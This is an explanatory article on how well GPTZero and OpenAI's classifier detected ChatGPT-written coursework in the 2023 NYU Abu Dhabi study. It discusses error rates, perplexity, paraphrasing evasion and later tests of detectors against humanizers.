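# How well AI detectors identified ChatGPT coursework in Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki's 2023 study

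## The coursework study and the detectors it tested

In 2023, researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi tested whether two AI text detectors could tell ChatGPT's answers to university questions from students' answers. Such detectors are software that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Neither could reliably tell the answers apart. GPTZero wrongly flagged 18% of the students' answers as AI-written and missed 32% of ChatGPT's, while OpenAI's AI text classifier wrongly flagged 5% and missed 49%. After a paraphrasing tool reworded ChatGPT's answers, each detector missed at least 95% of them.

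Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported these results in *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*. The paper has 39 authors, all at NYU Abu Dhabi. Hazem Ibrahim, a research assistant, is listed first, and Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki are listed last. A contributions note in the preprint credits Rahwan and Zaki with conceiving the study and designing the research, and the university's announcement, *The Academic Reality of ChatGPT*, names them as the study's leaders.

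Rahwan and Zaki are both computer scientists. Rahwan is an associate professor who directs the Data Science and AI Lab and works on artificial intelligence and computational social science, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Talal Rahwan* page. Zaki, an assistant professor when the study came out, works mainly on wireless and cellular networks, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Yasir Zaki* page. No one from GPTZero or OpenAI is among the authors, so the study was an outside test of finished products.

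The detector test was one of the study's three parts. In another, graders marked ChatGPT's answers alongside the students' without knowing that any came from a machine, and ChatGPT did as well as the students or better in nine of the 32 courses. The third part surveyed students and educators about using ChatGPT for schoolwork.

### How the two detectors worked

Edward Tian put GPTZero online on 2 January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, and more than 30,000 people tried it within a week, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. The version the study tested relied heavily on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text's words.

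A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the words that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text. That number shrinks as a text gets longer, whatever the text is like, so it cannot serve to compare a paragraph with a page. Perplexity corrects for length. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* defines it, for a text W of N words, as

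perplexity(W) = P(w₁, w₂, …, w_N)^(−1/N)

or, in words, one divided by the probability of the text, with the Nth root then taken of the result.

If a model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of the inverse, 64, which is about 2.8. If each word had a probability of 0.1 instead, the product would be 1/10,000 and the perplexity would be 10. The text would then be as hard to predict, on average, as if each word had been drawn from ten equally likely ones.

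Low perplexity suggests machine writing because language models tend to produce words that language models rate as probable. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian gives the example of a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". Continuing with the likely word "assistant" would keep perplexity low, while "potato" would raise it and make it more likely that a person wrote the sentence. Tian's rule of thumb was that a text scoring above 85 was more likely than not written by a person, though he also wrote that perplexity has no absolute scale.

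The reason it has none is that perplexity depends on the model doing the scoring as well as on the text. In the textbook chapter, the same 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* score 962 under a crude model that considers each word alone and 109 under one that also takes account of the two words before it. GPTZero did its scoring with a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, according to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), and it used that same model whichever chatbot was under suspicion. What GPTZero measured, then, was how predictable ChatGPT's prose looked to a much weaker predecessor. (One sentence in that paper gives high perplexity as the sign of a machine. This is a slip; the sign is low perplexity.)

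GPTZero's second measure was burstiness, the standard deviation of the perplexity scores of a text's sentences. Tian reasoned that people mix plain sentences with odd ones, while a model's sentences are more evenly predictable, so low burstiness also suggests that a machine wrote the text. According to GPTZero's help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, the detector combined the two measures with several other features of the document, so nobody could reproduce its results from perplexity alone.

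Such a method is difficult to apply to coursework because it measures predictability, and students often have good reason to write predictably. A correct definition of a standard term, in the lecturer's wording, should score as predictable whether a student or ChatGPT wrote it.

OpenAI's classifier, launched on 31 January 2023, was instead a language model trained further on pairs of texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by AI. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company gathered texts it believed to be human, divided each into a prompt and a response, and had a range of language models, some from other organizations, respond to the same prompts. Training adjusts the classifier to separate the two kinds of response. No one specifies which features it should use, and there is no formula like the one above that a person could calculate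 by hand. OpenAI set a high threshold for flagging text so that few human writers would be falsely accused, but this also let more AI text through.

OpenAI said in its announcement that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and unreliable on computer code. It warned that the classifier could be extremely confident in a wrong answer when the input was very unlike its training data. OpenAI also said the classifier could not tell whether a person or an AI wrote fully predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

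Both detectors sorted texts into five categories. GPTZero's ranged from "likely to be written entirely by a human" to "likely to be written entirely by AI", and OpenAI's ranged from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. Ibrahim and colleagues counted a text as flagged, meaning classified as wholly or partly AI-written, if it fell into either of the two categories at the AI end. They counted the inconclusive middle category as "human".

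Under that rule, a detector can make two kinds of error. It can flag a human-written text, which is a false positive, or fail to flag an AI-written text, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it misses. In a university, a false positive puts an honest student under suspicion, and a false negative lets a student pass off a ChatGPT answer as their own. One rate can't be calculated from the other, because the first covers only human-written texts and the second only AI-written ones.

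### Building the test set

To measure both rates, the researchers needed answers whose authorship they knew. According to the university, 33 faculty members supplied material for 32 courses in eight disciplines. For each course, the instructor was to randomly select ten questions from past labs, homework, quizzes or exams, and three student answers to each question from earlier runs of the course. Students had to consent to the use of their work.

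Between 13 and 29 January 2023, the researchers generated ChatGPT answers to each question. They pasted in the question verbatim, with no further instruction, and pressed "Regenerate response" until they had three different answers. They first tested the detectors on these answers without editing them.

Real coursework makes the test more realistic than a collection of news articles or web pages would. The students' answers vary in quality and length, as they do in any class, and some are partly code. Because students and ChatGPT answered the same questions, a detector could not do well merely by recognizing subjects that one of them wrote about more.

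To be realistic, the test also had to include material that the detectors handled badly. Of the questions remaining in the detector test, 47 called for computer code, which OpenAI had said its classifier could not judge reliably. The rules set no minimum length for an answer and allowed fill-in-the-gap questions, so some answers may well have been shorter than OpenAI's 1,000-character mark. The study set out to learn how detectors perform when instructors use them, and an instructor checking programming homework would also go beyond the product's stated limits, although a developer could fairly object to a test that did so.

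The researchers excluded multiple-choice questions, questions longer than two paragraphs, and anything with images or attachments, so the test lacks some common kinds of coursework, such as critiques of an attached report. The courses also all came from one university.

The study used student answers from earlier runs of each course. This matters most for the false-positive rate, which is meaningful only if humans wrote the "human" answers. If the researchers had collected homework in the spring of 2023, they could not have told a wrongly flagged student from a correctly flagged one. ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, so most work from earlier runs should predate it. Human authorship is likely but not certain, because a course that ended in December 2022 would overlap with ChatGPT's first weeks, and the paper does not date the individual answers. The sample also shows how students wrote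 before they had chatbots at hand, and later students may write differently.

The bare prompts are harder to defend as a representation of how students cheat. They make authorship certain, treat every course the same way, and match the laziest misuse, in which a student copies the question into ChatGPT and submits the answer unchanged. But they leave out students who instruct the model, for example by asking for a plainer style or supplying their own notes, and students who mix its sentences with their own. Every answer in the set was written wholly by a student or wholly by ChatGPT, so GPTZero's fourth category, "includes parts written by AI", was never literally correct, though the researchers counted it as a flag.

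Later work suggests that this is a large omission. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) argue in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* that most detection research relies on similarly simple assumptions about who wrote what, while people writing with AI often go back and forth with it. They had 99 people write more than 350 texts, most of them with a language model available, and logged every prompt and edit. The detectors they tested on these texts often did well only under particular definitions of "AI-generated".

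A student survey also suggests that only a minority of students now submit an unedited AI answer to a bare question. In the *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026) from HEPI, a British higher-education think tank, 94% of students said that they used generative AI to help with assessed work, but only 12% put AI-generated text directly into it. The Decoder, a news site, reported that 25% of students in the same survey generated text and edited it before submitting. These students were British and answered almost three years after the Abu Dhabi team collected its answers, and students may have used AI more crudely in January 2023.

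The researchers dropped 40 of the 320 questions because their answers consisted entirely of equations, which neither detector could read. Each of the remaining 280 questions had three student answers and three from ChatGPT, so the researchers tested the detectors on 840 of each. Dropping the equations was reasonable, since a verdict on them would have been meaningless, but it makes the tools look slightly better because the error rates exclude assignments made up entirely of equations, where neither detector can help an instructor.

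The figure of 840 also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Three students answering the same question will often say similar things, and a regenerated ChatGPT answer counted as new if its wording differed at all. A detector that misclassified one answer to a question was probably more likely to misclassify the other two.

### Publication and the end of both detectors

OpenAI released its classifier, one of the two detectors in the study, on 31 January 2023. The researchers must have tested it between then and 7 May, when the preprint appeared with the detector results. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July, citing its "low rate of accuracy", five weeks before *Scientific Reports* published the study on 24 August.

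In its notice, OpenAI did not link the withdrawal to the Abu Dhabi results. The company had already reported at launch that the classifier caught only 26% of the AI-written texts in a deliberately hard test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones.

GPTZero is still on the market, but in autumn 2023 the company replaced its original method, based on perplexity and burstiness, with a deep-learning design. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, describe the current detector as a classifier trained on large collections of human and AI text, which makes it more like the tool OpenAI withdrew than Tian's original. It also has a "mixed" class for documents that combine the two. Ibrahim and colleagues measured their rates for GPTZero on the version that was online in the first months of 2023.

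## Measuring how often the detectors misjudged unedited answers

### From five verdicts to two error rates

Ibrahim and colleagues ran both detectors on the 840 student answers and on 840 unedited ChatGPT answers. They counted only the two most AI-leaning of the five possible verdicts as flags.

Ibrahim and colleagues made the debatable choice to count the middle verdict as "human", reasoning that a student is "innocent until proven otherwise". GPTZero worded this verdict as "more information is needed", and OpenAI worded it as unclear. A teacher who gets either has no evidence to act on, so in practice the student is as safe as if the detector had called the answer human.

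Under this rule, an inconclusive verdict on a student's answer counts as correct, so there are fewer false positives than if it counted as a flag. The same verdict on a ChatGPT answer counts as a miss, so there are more false negatives. The size of these effects depends on how often a detector gives an inconclusive verdict.

OpenAI's classifier gave it very often, at least on the deliberately hard "challenge set" that the company used for its own evaluation. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* lists the share of texts that fell into each category. Half of the human-written texts and 34% of the AI-written ones came out as "unclear". The same verdicts therefore give very different error rates depending on where the line falls:

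| Verdicts counted as flags | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely" only | 9% | 74% |
| "Possibly" and "likely" (the study's rule) | 30% | 46% |
| "Unclear", "possibly" and "likely" | 80% | 12% |

The study's rule is sensible for a teacher deciding whether to pursue a case, but it is harsher on the detectors than a pure test of accuracy would be, since a detector that declines to answer has arguably not made a mistake. The researchers also did not fully apply their own reasoning. "Possibly AI-generated" hardly proves anything either, so a strict presumption of innocence would have counted that verdict as human too. OpenAI's classifier would then have flagged the same number of students or, more likely, fewer, and missed at least as many ChatGPT answers.

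### Error rates on the coursework

Ibrahim and colleagues reported their results as whole percentages, so the counts below are approximate.

| Detector | Student answers flagged (false positives) | ChatGPT answers missed (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 18% (about 151 of 840) | 32% (about 269 of 840) |
| OpenAI's AI text classifier | 5% (about 42 of 840) | 49% (about 412 of 840) |

GPTZero caught 17 percentage points more of ChatGPT's answers than OpenAI's classifier did, but it also flagged 13 points more of the students' answers. Humans wrote half the texts in the test and ChatGPT wrote the other half, so GPTZero was right about 75% of the time and OpenAI's classifier about 73%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The two tools were about equally good at telling human answers from ChatGPT's and differed mainly in how readily they flagged a text.

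The difference between GPTZero's 18% false positive rate and OpenAI's 5% is too large to put down to chance. Even if the three student answers to each question were so alike that they counted as one observation, leaving 280 observations instead of 840, the margin of error would be only about 4.5 points either way for GPTZero and 2.6 points for OpenAI.

Results also varied between courses. In every discipline, the detectors wrongly flagged students' work in some courses and missed ChatGPT's work in some. The researchers plotted the rates for each course, but the plot is a poor basis for ranking courses. Each course supplied at most 30 student answers, so a single flag raises its false-positive rate by more than three percentage points. A course with no false positives could still have a true rate of around 10%.

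In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the detectors' unreliability partly to their "propensity" to classify human-written answers as AI-generated. This describes GPTZero, which flagged nearly one student answer in five, better than it describes OpenAI's classifier. Even GPTZero, though, missed more ChatGPT answers than it wrongly flagged student ones. The main weakness of OpenAI's classifier was that it missed half of the ChatGPT answers, and it made roughly ten times as many errors in students' favor as against them. Its 5% false-positive rate can still do a lot of harm in a university, but it does not show a general tendency to mistake human writing for AI output.

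### The developers' own figures and warnings

OpenAI's published figures, 74% of AI-written texts missed and 9% of human-written ones flagged, look worse than the study's on both counts.

The difference between OpenAI's miss rate and the study's comes almost entirely from the cut-off. OpenAI's classifier gave each text a score between 0 and 1. For its headline figures, OpenAI counted only texts labelled "likely" AI-generated, those scoring above 0.98. Ibrahim and colleagues also counted "possibly", which began at 0.9. Under their rule, the classifier would have missed 46% of the AI texts in OpenAI's challenge set, close to the 49% it missed in the coursework.

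The study's looser cut-off can't explain the gap in false positives, because it should have produced more of them. On the challenge set, the study's rule would have flagged 30% of human texts, six times the share of student answers that the classifier flagged in Abu Dhabi. Much of the gap must come from differences between the texts, which also mattered in OpenAI's own tests. One common measure of a detector is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Decoder reported that the classifier scored 0.97 on OpenAI's validation set and only 0.66 on the challenge set.

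The students' answers may have been easier to classify because they resembled some of the training data. OpenAI trained its classifier partly on people's written responses to prompts, which are similar to homework answers. This explanation is a guess, and OpenAI had not evaluated the classifier on student essays when it released it.

OpenAI's classifier may owe its low false-positive rate to how the researchers handled short answers rather than to accuracy. Its web version refused to score texts under 1,000 characters. Some answers in the study were probably shorter than that, but the main text of the paper does not explain what the researchers did with them. If they treated a refusal as an inconclusive verdict, every short answer would have counted as "human". That would have lowered the false-positive rate and raised the false-negative rate, which fits the pattern in OpenAI's results.

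OpenAI's warning about computer code matters less. The detectors missed about half of ChatGPT's answers to the 47 questions that called for code. OpenAI's classifier missed about half of ChatGPT's answers overall, so excluding those questions would barely have changed its result. GPTZero's result would have improved slightly. If it also missed half of the 141 ChatGPT answers to those questions, it missed about 28% of the rest, compared with 32% overall.

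The warning about predictable text is harder to check because the paper's main results do not report short factual answers and fill-in-the-blank answers separately. These can be almost as predictable as the answers consisting entirely of equations, which the researchers removed. OpenAI also advised against using the classifier as the main basis for any decision.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (Orenstrakh, Karnalim and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPTZero's developer claimed 88% accuracy on human text and 72% on AI text. This amounts to a false-positive rate of 12% and a false-negative rate of 28%. The Abu Dhabi results were somewhat worse.

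### Other tests from 2023

Orenstrakh and colleagues ran the closest comparison. In April 2023 they tested eight detectors, including both from Rahwan and Zaki's study, on assignments that computing students had written between 2016 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. They used only prose, excluded texts under 1,000 characters and cut longer ones to 2,500.

OpenAI's classifier flagged 6 of the 114 English submissions by students, or about 5%, the same rate as in Abu Dhabi. Because all of these texts were long enough for the tool to accept, the matching rate makes it less likely that short answers produced the Abu Dhabi figure, though it doesn't rule that out. The classifier also missed 8 of 20 ChatGPT texts in English, which is compatible with the 49% in the larger study given the small sample.

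GPTZero did far worse than in Abu Dhabi. It flagged 52 of the 114 student submissions, or 46%, and missed 11 of the 20 ChatGPT texts, so it was slightly more likely to flag a student's work than ChatGPT's. However, 101 of the submissions were reports for the same assignment, on how two companies used databases and data centers. Students describing the same technology in formal prose may all have written the kind of predictable sentences that GPTZero flagged, and another assignment could have given a quite different rate. GPTZero may also have changed between the two studies, since Orenstrakh and colleagues describe a version with four verdicts, while Ibrahim and colleagues list five.

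The same comparison raises a problem for the Abu Dhabi abstract's broader conclusion about "current AI-text classifiers" in general. Orenstrakh and colleagues ranked eight detectors by accuracy, and GPTZero came last, with OpenAI's classifier second to last. The best, a commercial product called CopyLeaks, flagged one of the 114 student submissions and caught 19 of the 20 ChatGPT texts. A sample of 20 is small, but the ranking suggests that Ibrahim and colleagues tested two well-known detectors that were well below the best available that spring.

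Language also made a large difference. OpenAI's classifier, which the company had recommended only for English, classified none of ten student texts in Spanish as human. GPTZero classified nine of them correctly but missed all ten of ChatGPT's Spanish texts.

Even in English, false positives could depend heavily on the writer's first language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classified the American essays almost perfectly but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

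The essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler phrasing, which a perplexity-based detector can't distinguish from the predictable text a machine produces. GPTZero's 18% in Abu Dhabi is an average over all the students in the sample, and the paper's main text doesn't break it down by first language. If the same bias affected those results, the risk was much higher than 18% for some groups of students and much lower for others.

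### Tests of newer detectors on human text

The review *AI for scientific integrity* describes the Abu Dhabi study as an early attempt to evaluate detectors. Most recent tests show far fewer false positives. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested GPTZero and Pangram, another commercial detector, on 1,992 passages people wrote before 2020. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of them, or about 14 passages. Pangram flagged none at cut-offs of 0.5 and above. Both also caught nearly all the AI-written passages, with GPTZero missing at most 3% of those from any one model.

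Jabarian and Imas varied the cut-off to see how each detector's false positives and misses changed. Raising the cut-off normally reduces false positives but increases misses. GPTZero's false-positive rate, however, stayed at 0.7% whether the cut-off was 0.1 or 0.9, so the human passages it got wrong had scores of at least 0.9. A teacher who acted only on high scores would still have accused the same 14 authors. OpenAI's old classifier put half of the human texts in its challenge set in the middle category, whereas the newer GPTZero rarely gave intermediate scores, even to texts it misjudged.

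These results come from an easier test than university coursework. Just over half of the human-written passages were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, reviews and résumés. All came from public datasets, which the detectors' developers could have used for training. Length also mattered. With a cut-off tuned to each genre, GPTZero flagged none of the résumés, which averaged almost 800 words, but 2.4% of the Amazon reviews, which averaged 80. Many homework answers are closer in length to the reviews.

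GPTZero claims a false positive rate below 0.03% for its latest model, based on internal testing. At that rate, Jabarian and Imas would have expected fewer than one false positive in their sample, but they tested an earlier version.

Admissions essays are closer to coursework. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Three of the six admissions cycles came before applicants could have used ChatGPT much, so almost any flag in those cycles was a false positive. The researchers found virtually none, even though they counted an applicant as flagged if GPTZero flagged just one essay.

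However, they used a much stricter rule than the Abu Dhabi team. They counted an essay only if GPTZero labelled it "AI written" with high confidence, and excluded the "mixed" label. Looser rules, such as one that also counted "mixed" essays, gave broadly similar main results. Ibrahim and colleagues had counted GPTZero's "includes parts written by AI" as a flag, so part of the apparent improvement since 2023 may come from counting differently. This difference is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because Jabarian and Imas found a rate of 0.7% at every cut-off they tried.

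By contrast, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, dropped GPTZero from their test on healthcare-education articles after a pilot in which it often labelled human-written text as mainly AI. The pilot used the introductions to five articles by members of their own team. That is a tiny sample, but chance is a poor explanation. If GPTZero's true false-positive rate on such prose were 0.7%, it would misjudge two or more of five texts only about once in 2,000 tries. It seems more likely that formal academic introductions are harder for it than novels and news, or that the free website behaved differently from the version other researchers used. The three detectors that Cheng and colleagues kept rated 30 human-written introductions as between 1.6% and 6.5% AI on average.

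The evidence on second-language writers conflicts more sharply. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English proficiency test. Yet *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a 2026 systematic review, reports a median false-positive rate across six experiments of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones. A median across several experiments is weak evidence about any one current detector, and the review's figure is close to the one from the 2023 TOEFL test. Isley and colleagues' admissions study is better evidence about the current GPTZero because it tested a recent version on thousands of real applications. But applicants to a selective master's program probably write better English than many undergraduates, and they had a strong incentive to polish their essays. In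 the commentary *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Do (2026), the founder of an education-technology company, compares the TOEFL result with a study that found no false positives in 160 student assignments and concludes that no single accuracy figure applies everywhere.

Almost all these low rates are for work written and edited without AI. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment in which detectors classified 97% to 100% of human-written letters as human. After ChatGPT polished the same letters, the detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Whether a university should treat such a flag as a mistake depends on whether it lets students edit with AI.

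## Testing whether paraphrased answers were still detected

A student can use software to reword a ChatGPT answer before submitting it. To test how much this affected detection, Ibrahim and colleagues put ChatGPT's answers through Quillbot, a paraphrasing tool popular with students, and ran both detectors again on the reworded text.

Quillbot does not work on computer code, so the researchers left out the 47 questions that required code. The other 233 questions had three ChatGPT answers each, or 699 in all. Quillbot produced several versions of each answer. The researchers counted an answer as having escaped detection if at least one version was no longer flagged, even if the detector's new verdict was only inconclusive.

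| Detector | ChatGPT answers missed, unedited | ChatGPT answers missed, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 32% | 95% (about 664 of 699) |
| OpenAI's AI text classifier | 49% | 98% (about 685 of 699) |

The rewording worked in every course tested and often raised the miss rate to 100%.

The unedited column includes the code questions, but the paraphrased column does not. Without those questions, GPTZero probably missed about 28% of the unedited answers, so paraphrasing raised its miss rate slightly more than the published figures show. The rate for OpenAI's classifier stays at about 49%. On these estimates, GPTZero flagged about 500 of the 699 unedited answers, and about 93% of those went undetected after paraphrasing. For OpenAI's classifier, the share was about 96%.

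### Why rewording can remove a flag

GPTZero relied heavily on perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text's words. A paraphrasing tool raises perplexity by replacing some of ChatGPT's likely words with less likely ones. For example, four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8. If a synonym with a probability of 0.01 replaces the first word, perplexity rises to about 7.5, though the meaning may hardly change. The words after the synonym may also become harder to predict, since the model bases each prediction on the words before it.

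Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured this effect on nine freely available detectors, each set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. One detector averages the logarithms of the words' probabilities, which is another form of perplexity. It caught 21% of unaltered AI texts, but only 9% after some words were replaced with synonyms. The detection rate of Binoculars, a more advanced detector that compares the predictions of two related language models, fell from 74% to 30%. The synonyms also made human texts look less machine-like, but they moved Binoculars' scores for AI texts more than twice as far. Shill and Nandi attribute this to AI text consisting largely of high-probability words, so that replacing them lowers the probabilities more.

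Classifiers that learn from examples of human and AI text seem less sensitive to paraphrasing. The two classifiers of this kind in the same test fell from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%. Shportko and Verbitsky (2026), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, found a similar difference with a humanizer, a tool sold to rewrite AI text so that it passes as human. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Binoculars dropped from 0.75 to 0.55 and a trained classifier from 0.76 to 0.66, though the second score in each pair comes from only 201 reworded texts.

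OpenAI's tool was a trained classifier, so perplexity does not explain why it did even worse than GPTZero in Abu Dhabi. Its high threshold was probably one reason. The tool had missed half of the answers even before they were paraphrased, and a small drop in score could change a "possibly AI-generated" verdict to an inconclusive one, which counted as undetected. Paraphrased text may also have differed from the AI text in the tool's training data.

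### What the 95% and 98% figures measure

The researchers measured how often at least one of several versions escaped. That is a different quantity from the chance that any single version escapes. Suppose, for illustration, that there were five versions of each answer and that each had the same independent chance p of losing GPTZero's flag. The share of flagged answers with at least one escaping version would be

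1 − (1 − p)⁵

which reaches 93% when p is only about 41%. A student who reworded an answer once, without seeing the detector's verdict, would then have gone undetected about 58% of the time, including the 28% of answers that GPTZero missed anyway. Versions of the same answer resemble one another, so their chances are not really independent, and this pushes the figure above 58%. The published 95% is the ceiling. The rule also looked only for flags that answers lost, although rewording may have added flags to some answers that the detectors had previously missed.

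Ibrahim and colleagues counted escapes separately for each detector. An answer could therefore count as having escaped both even if no single version did.

The paper reports no grades for the paraphrased answers. ChatGPT's good marks elsewhere in the study were for unedited work, and some of the paraphrased answers that escaped detection may have been clumsy or wrong. Students also use paraphrasing tools on their own prose, but the paper reports no test of whether the detectors would have flagged the result.

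The test showed that for almost any flagged answer, an easily available tool, not necessarily meant for evasion, could produce at least one paraphrase that the detector did not flag.

### A 2023 test with one version of each text

Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, also used Quillbot, but they made only one reworded version of each text. They ran 14 detectors between March and May 2023. On average, the detectors missed about 20% of unedited ChatGPT texts, 52% of those edited by hand and 71% of those reworded by Quillbot. There were only nine reworded texts, so the results for any one detector are rough. Still, for a student who reworded a text once that spring, the chance of going undetected was probably closer to 71% than to 95%.

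OpenAI's classifier missed 7 of the 9 reworded texts, which fits the Abu Dhabi result reasonably well. GPTZero missed only 1 of the 9, which does not fit at all, probably because it flagged texts very readily. It flagged 42 of the 54 texts in the whole test, including 9 of the 18 written by humans, so its success with reworded text is worth little. Six of those 9 human-written texts were machine translations into English. Weber-Wulff and colleagues may also have tested a different version of GPTZero from the one in Abu Dhabi, since they list three possible verdicts for it, none of them inconclusive.

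Turnitin, which many universities already used to check for plagiarism, did best overall. It flagged none of the human texts and caught all 18 unedited ChatGPT texts, but it missed 6 of the 9 reworded ones.

### The Notre Dame test of current detectors

The detectors in those two studies are now obsolete. Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame published a much more current test in August 2026, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 were from 2013–2015, before people could have used chatbots to write them, and 336 were from 2023–2025.

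Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced three new texts for each paper: an edit of the abstract made without seeing the article, an edit made with the article as context, and a new abstract written from the article alone. The researchers scored the originals and the AI versions with GPTZero and Pangram, counting any score of 0.5 or more as a flag. They then put all the texts through a commercial humanizer and scored them again.

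| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| AI edit of the abstract alone | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| AI edit with the article as context | 80–82% | 45–51% |
| Fresh abstract by AI | 97% | 84–85% |
| All three kinds of AI text, after the humanizer | 2–3% | 4% |

(Where there is a range, it covers the two periods.)

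Before the humanizer was used, Pangram and GPTZero both did far better than the detectors of 2023. Neither flagged any of the 306 older originals, although a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 1%. Pangram missed about 3% of the new AI abstracts, and GPTZero missed about 15%.

After the texts were run through the humanizer, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of the AI texts, up from 14–19% for Pangram and 38–44% for GPTZero. These rates combine fresh abstracts with edited ones, which the detectors had missed more often even before humanizing. For the 2013–2015 papers, Pangram's average score for the fresh abstracts alone fell from 0.975, close to certainty that AI wrote them, to zero. Karr and colleagues made only one humanized version of each text, so their results, unlike the Abu Dhabi figures, did not depend on picking the best of several.

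The Notre Dame team also humanized the original abstracts, a comparison the Abu Dhabi study lacked. Among the 2023–2025 papers, Pangram flagged 3.3% of the humanized originals and 3.4% of the humanized AI texts, so its flags were practically no help in identifying which humanized texts had come from Gemini.

The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because some of the writers may have used AI. Pangram flagged 2% of recent chemistry abstracts but 27% of recent theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues found that detector scores rose with the density of long and academic words, and warn that detectors behave unevenly across disciplines. But neither detector flagged any of the older theology or political science abstracts, so it seems at least as likely that recent authors in those fields used AI more as that the detectors are biased against their prose.

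A human author had supplied the content of the lightly edited abstracts, yet their flag rate was at least nine times that of AI texts that had been through the humanizer. "Lightly" is a loose description, since the researchers asked Gemini to improve the prose in general, not only to correct grammar.

Published abstracts differ from coursework because they are short, formal and written by experienced writers. Karr and colleagues also used only one AI model and one humanizer, and they did not check whether the rewritten texts kept their scientific meaning. The humanizer seems to have made the writing worse. It lengthened texts by about a quarter on average, and in one example, which the researchers' software selected for its large fall in score, the average sentence grew from 26 words to 62. A lecturer might well find such long sentences odd without using a detector.

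*Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) used actual student work to test 13 detectors on more than 280,000 samples of coursework, theses and code. The detectors did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on code and short assignments. A mixture of editing techniques let up to 88% of AI-generated content escape detection. That figure is a worst case, not an average, but it suggests that the Notre Dame result is not limited to abstracts.

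### Ordinary paraphrasing and retrained detectors

Ordinary rewording, which is closer to what Quillbot did in 2023, now seems to hide AI text much less than humanizers, which are built to defeat detectors. When Shill and Nandi ran each text once through a paraphrasing model from 2023, Binoculars' detection rate fell only from 74% to 68%. The paraphrasing model appears to leave its own traces, which some detectors pick up. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had AI models reword their own output. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 94% to 83%, and that of Fast-DetectGPT, a similar detector, fell from 91% to 78%.

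These experiments suggest that the result of the Abu Dhabi test depended partly on how crude the detectors were. In Shill and Nandi's test, the detector that in effect measures only perplexity caught 21% of AI texts before paraphrasing and 6% afterwards, a far larger proportional drop than for Binoculars. None of the experiments used Quillbot or a commercial detector, so they do not show how the Abu Dhabi test would turn out today.

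In the same experiments, detectors flagged human writing more often after it was reworded. At settings that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of those that Shill and Nandi had paraphrased and 15% of those that Perrone and Romano had an AI model rewrite. Fast-DetectGPT flagged up to 20% and 31%, respectively. A student who runs an original essay through a rewording tool may therefore be much more likely to be flagged.

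Pangram 4, a newer version than the one in the Notre Dame study, is also highly sensitive to AI wording. *IdeaLens* (2026) reduced documents to outlines and had AI paraphrase them. Pangram 4 then rated almost none of the wording as human, even where it had rated the original almost entirely human.

Developers have tried to help detectors catch humanized text by training them on reworded writing. In *DAMAGE* (2025), Pangram's staff studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and presented a detector that they said could catch text even from humanizers it had not been trained on. Thomas, Adam and Cui announced similar improvements to GPTZero and said it could now handle tools including Quillbot and the humanizer from the Notre Dame study. GPTZero's *Detecting AI Humanized Text* reports that its detector caught 93.5% of text from more than 12 paraphrasing tools, compared with 50.2% for Pangram.

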